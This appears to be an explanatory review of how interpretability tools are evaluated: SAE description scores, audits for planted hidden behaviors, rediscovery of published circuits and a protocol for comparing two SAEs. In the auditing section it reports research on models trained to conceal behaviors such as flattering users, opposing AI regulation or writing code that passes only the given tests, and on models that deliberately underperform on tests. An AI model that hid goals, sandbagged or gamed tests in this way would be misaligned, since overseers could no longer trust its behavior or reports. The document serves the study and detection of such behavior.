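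DAFI's input score includes near misses, which the old simulation tests mostly lacked. A language model writes texts that should activate the latent and similar texts that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the first group that activates the latent and the share of the second that doesn't, so shares of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.72. DAFI averaged 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. On promoted words, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues that writes its description only once.

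The agent had revised its descriptions for up to ten rounds to raise these scores, then returned the version from the best round. The reported lead therefore comes from the selection loop. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the judgments, and it agreed with the original judge on 87.1% of pass-or-fail decisions about promoted words and 80.4% of those about the connection. Two researchers who did not know the scores rated 40 of the connections, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.81 and 0.78. These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of one judge explains the lead. They can't correct for luck in the evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol received the same evidence as the first judge.

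Human agreement is also weaker evidence for connections than for intruders, because people are good at inventing connections. For example, DAFI connects a latent for the word "alone" with promoted words such as "horrible" and "cruel" by proposing that isolation evokes negative feelings. Shuffling the promoted words among latents and counting how many connections still pass would show how much of the score comes from raters inventing links.

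The most independent result in the paper is on AxBench, the steering benchmark. Liu and colleagues used DAFI's descriptions to choose which of 500 latents to steer with, then evaluated the steering with the benchmark's own scores. Averaged over stricter and looser selections, the chosen latents steered 23.2% better than the unfiltered set. An existing filter did slightly worse than no filter.

### Looking for planted behaviors

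An audit, such as the auditing benchmark for NLAs, measures whether a tool helps investigators find a hidden behavior that researchers trained into a model. Uplift is the difference between the investigators' success rates with and without the tool.

Audits with human investigators in 2025 produced useful lessons but no good estimates of uplift. Three of four teams found the hidden goal in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, but SAEs were only one of several techniques they could use. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a single team tried to work out which of ten models were deliberately doing badly on tests. The team could not repeat the game once it knew the answers, so the researchers could not calculate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a technique that works after investigators know the answer might not have helped them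 find it.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the people with an agent that can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

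The best tools did not look inside the model. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with one in which a helper model writes varied openings and the target continues them as plain text outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped on some models and hurt on others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents about it and had weaker concealment training. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations instead. On models with stronger concealment training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

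Sheshadri and colleagues found it impractical to run full investigations while designing the tools, so they tuned the tools with quicker tests, such as whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of the behavior. Some tools that did well on these tests did not help the agent. The agent often ignored a tool, followed false leads from it, or failed to draw the right conclusion. In one case, the model's hidden behavior was to write code that passes only the given test cases. SAE latents pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior.

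The researchers sensibly reserved 12 models for this tuning, but the main results seem to include them. Six are among the 14 models on which activation-based tools helped most. The paper's showcase for SAEs also uses one of the 12. In it, the agent's success at finding opposition to AI regulation rose from one run in 16 to eight in 16. The tools may have worked there partly because the researchers had tuned them on that model. Reporting the other 44 models separately would show whether the tools also help on models they weren't tuned on.

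Another weakness of planted behaviors is that the training method can make them easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used several training methods and adjusted them until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Results still varied widely for an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on ordinary trained models. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers passed the quirk on by training a different model on the first one's answers. It was 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage, which is more like how an unwanted behavior might arise by accident.

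This may be because special training documents leave unusual traces that the tool detects. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained with many different methods, and matching the models on how strongly they show the behavior. Their models have only about a billion parameters, so the differences may not be the same size in larger models.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents search real conversations for odd behavior, instead of planting it, and find its cause by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the inputs a and b, the error occurred only once in 30, so the original names had caused the misreading. One such investigation costs about $1 to $2.

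The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and judged whether a given edit would change the behavior. The right answer was yes if the edit had shifted the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had shifted it by at most 15. Access to SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles did not make the predictor more accurate. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same result. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night optimizing the prompts and settings for each tool and found no uplift. Choosing the best settings normally makes a method look better than it is, so a failure after such a search is fairly convincing. Several of the researchers had also helped invent the tools.

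The predictor could not change the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment. The tools' explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never that one caused the other. NLA explanations stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A planted secret is easier to notice because it appears in the activations but not in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues admit that their test is a proxy too. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, and the tools matter most for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so.

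### Matching what experts have published

Researchers sometimes test an interpretability agent by checking whether it rediscovers a published result. The published result seems to provide ground truth without the work of planting a known answer in a model. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent had to explain the parts of six known circuits, which are groups of components that together perform one task. GPT-2 uses the best-known of these circuits to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones, and the agent seemed competitive with the experts.

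The result was hard to interpret because Claude could already describe the Mary-and-John circuit from memory. When the researchers asked about it directly, without letting Claude run any experiments, it listed the individual heads and their roles. Nobody would have suspected memorization from reading the analysis, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly didn't use the published terms, and gave imperfect answers. For another circuit, Claude could guess a mechanism close to the published one from the task alone.

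To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed their results with scrambled versions:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy fell sharply when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Accuracy hardly changed at lower levels, where Claude may have recognized the real pattern through the noise or filled the gaps from memory.

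The published answers can also be wrong. Experts had labeled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this would have lost points for disagreeing with the experts.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it copies. The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between two heads as

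distance = ½ (√JSD_look + √JSD_copy)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predicted next words change. They then check whether the agent has grouped similar heads together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

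| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones in every case, which suggests that the score measures something real. But it doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, so an agent that sorted the heads perfectly but described every group wrongly would get the maximum score. The score also covers only attention heads, and on the Pythia circuit it was almost uncorrelated with agreement with the experts. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

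They also suggest using it to choose the best of several runs, which would make it a selection score. In the table, the agent's average run was worse than the experts on all five circuits, but its best run beat them on three. If a paper selected runs by this score and then reported the same score, the agent would seem to outperform human researchers.

### A protocol for comparing two SAEs

Suppose a builder has an established SAE design, A, and a new one, B, and wants to know whether B is better. All the numbers below are invented except the probing threshold.

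1. **Fix the selection score.** The builder chooses fuzzing and writes down the text corpus, the way of drawing snippets, the explainer, the prompt and the scorer. Both designs use the same pipeline throughout, because van der Ben and colleagues found that such choices can matter more than the SAE design.

2. **Preregister the reporting measures.** Before training anything, the builder publishes a dated plan. The main measure is accuracy on 57 of the 113 probing datasets, which nobody on the project may use until the end. The second is an intervention test of random latents, with a judge from a different model family than the scorer. The plan also states the smallest difference worth reporting, which is 0.008 for probing, the threshold from Chanin's audit. Both results will appear in the paper whatever they are.

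3. **Count the versions.** Each design gets 20 settings, and the builder logs every run, including abandoned ones. Giving A only one setting would leave B with 19 extra chances to score well by luck.

4. **Retrain the winners.** The builder trains the best version of each design from five new random starts. A version that won because of a lucky start will lose its lead here.

5. **Run the controls.** The builder repeats fuzzing with shuffled descriptions, applies the best explanation-free rule to the same items, and trains both designs on networks with random weights, with the same amount of tuning.

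6. **Open the held-out test once.** The code for the final analysis must already work on other datasets, so that a bug doesn't force a second look.

7. **Add a simple baseline.** Logistic regression on the raw activations is a natural choice for probing.

The results might look like this:

| Measure | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, trained network | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Fuzzing, random networks | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
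| Fuzzing, shuffled descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Best explanation-free rule | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Probing, reserved datasets | 0.871 | 0.883 | 0.012 |
| Intervention test, 1,000 latents each | 49% | 50% | 1 point |
| Logistic regression, reserved datasets | 0.905 | 0.905 | – |

The fuzzing scores clearly depend on the descriptions, but three quarters of B's lead also appears on random networks. Most of that lead probably comes from latents that are easier to describe, such as detectors for single words, so the builder shouldn't present it as better insight into what the model learned.

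The probing gain is more convincing. If results from different random starts have a standard deviation of 0.005, the standard error of the difference is 0.005 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.003, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.019. B is therefore better at this task, though the gain may be smaller than the 0.008 in the plan. The interval for the intervention test is about 4 points either way, so that test doesn't show which design is better. Logistic regression is a better choice for someone who only wants a classifier, because it outperforms both designs.

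If the builder now changes B to improve the intervention result, the next version needs new datasets and a fresh sample of latents. Setting these aside at the start is easier than finding them later.
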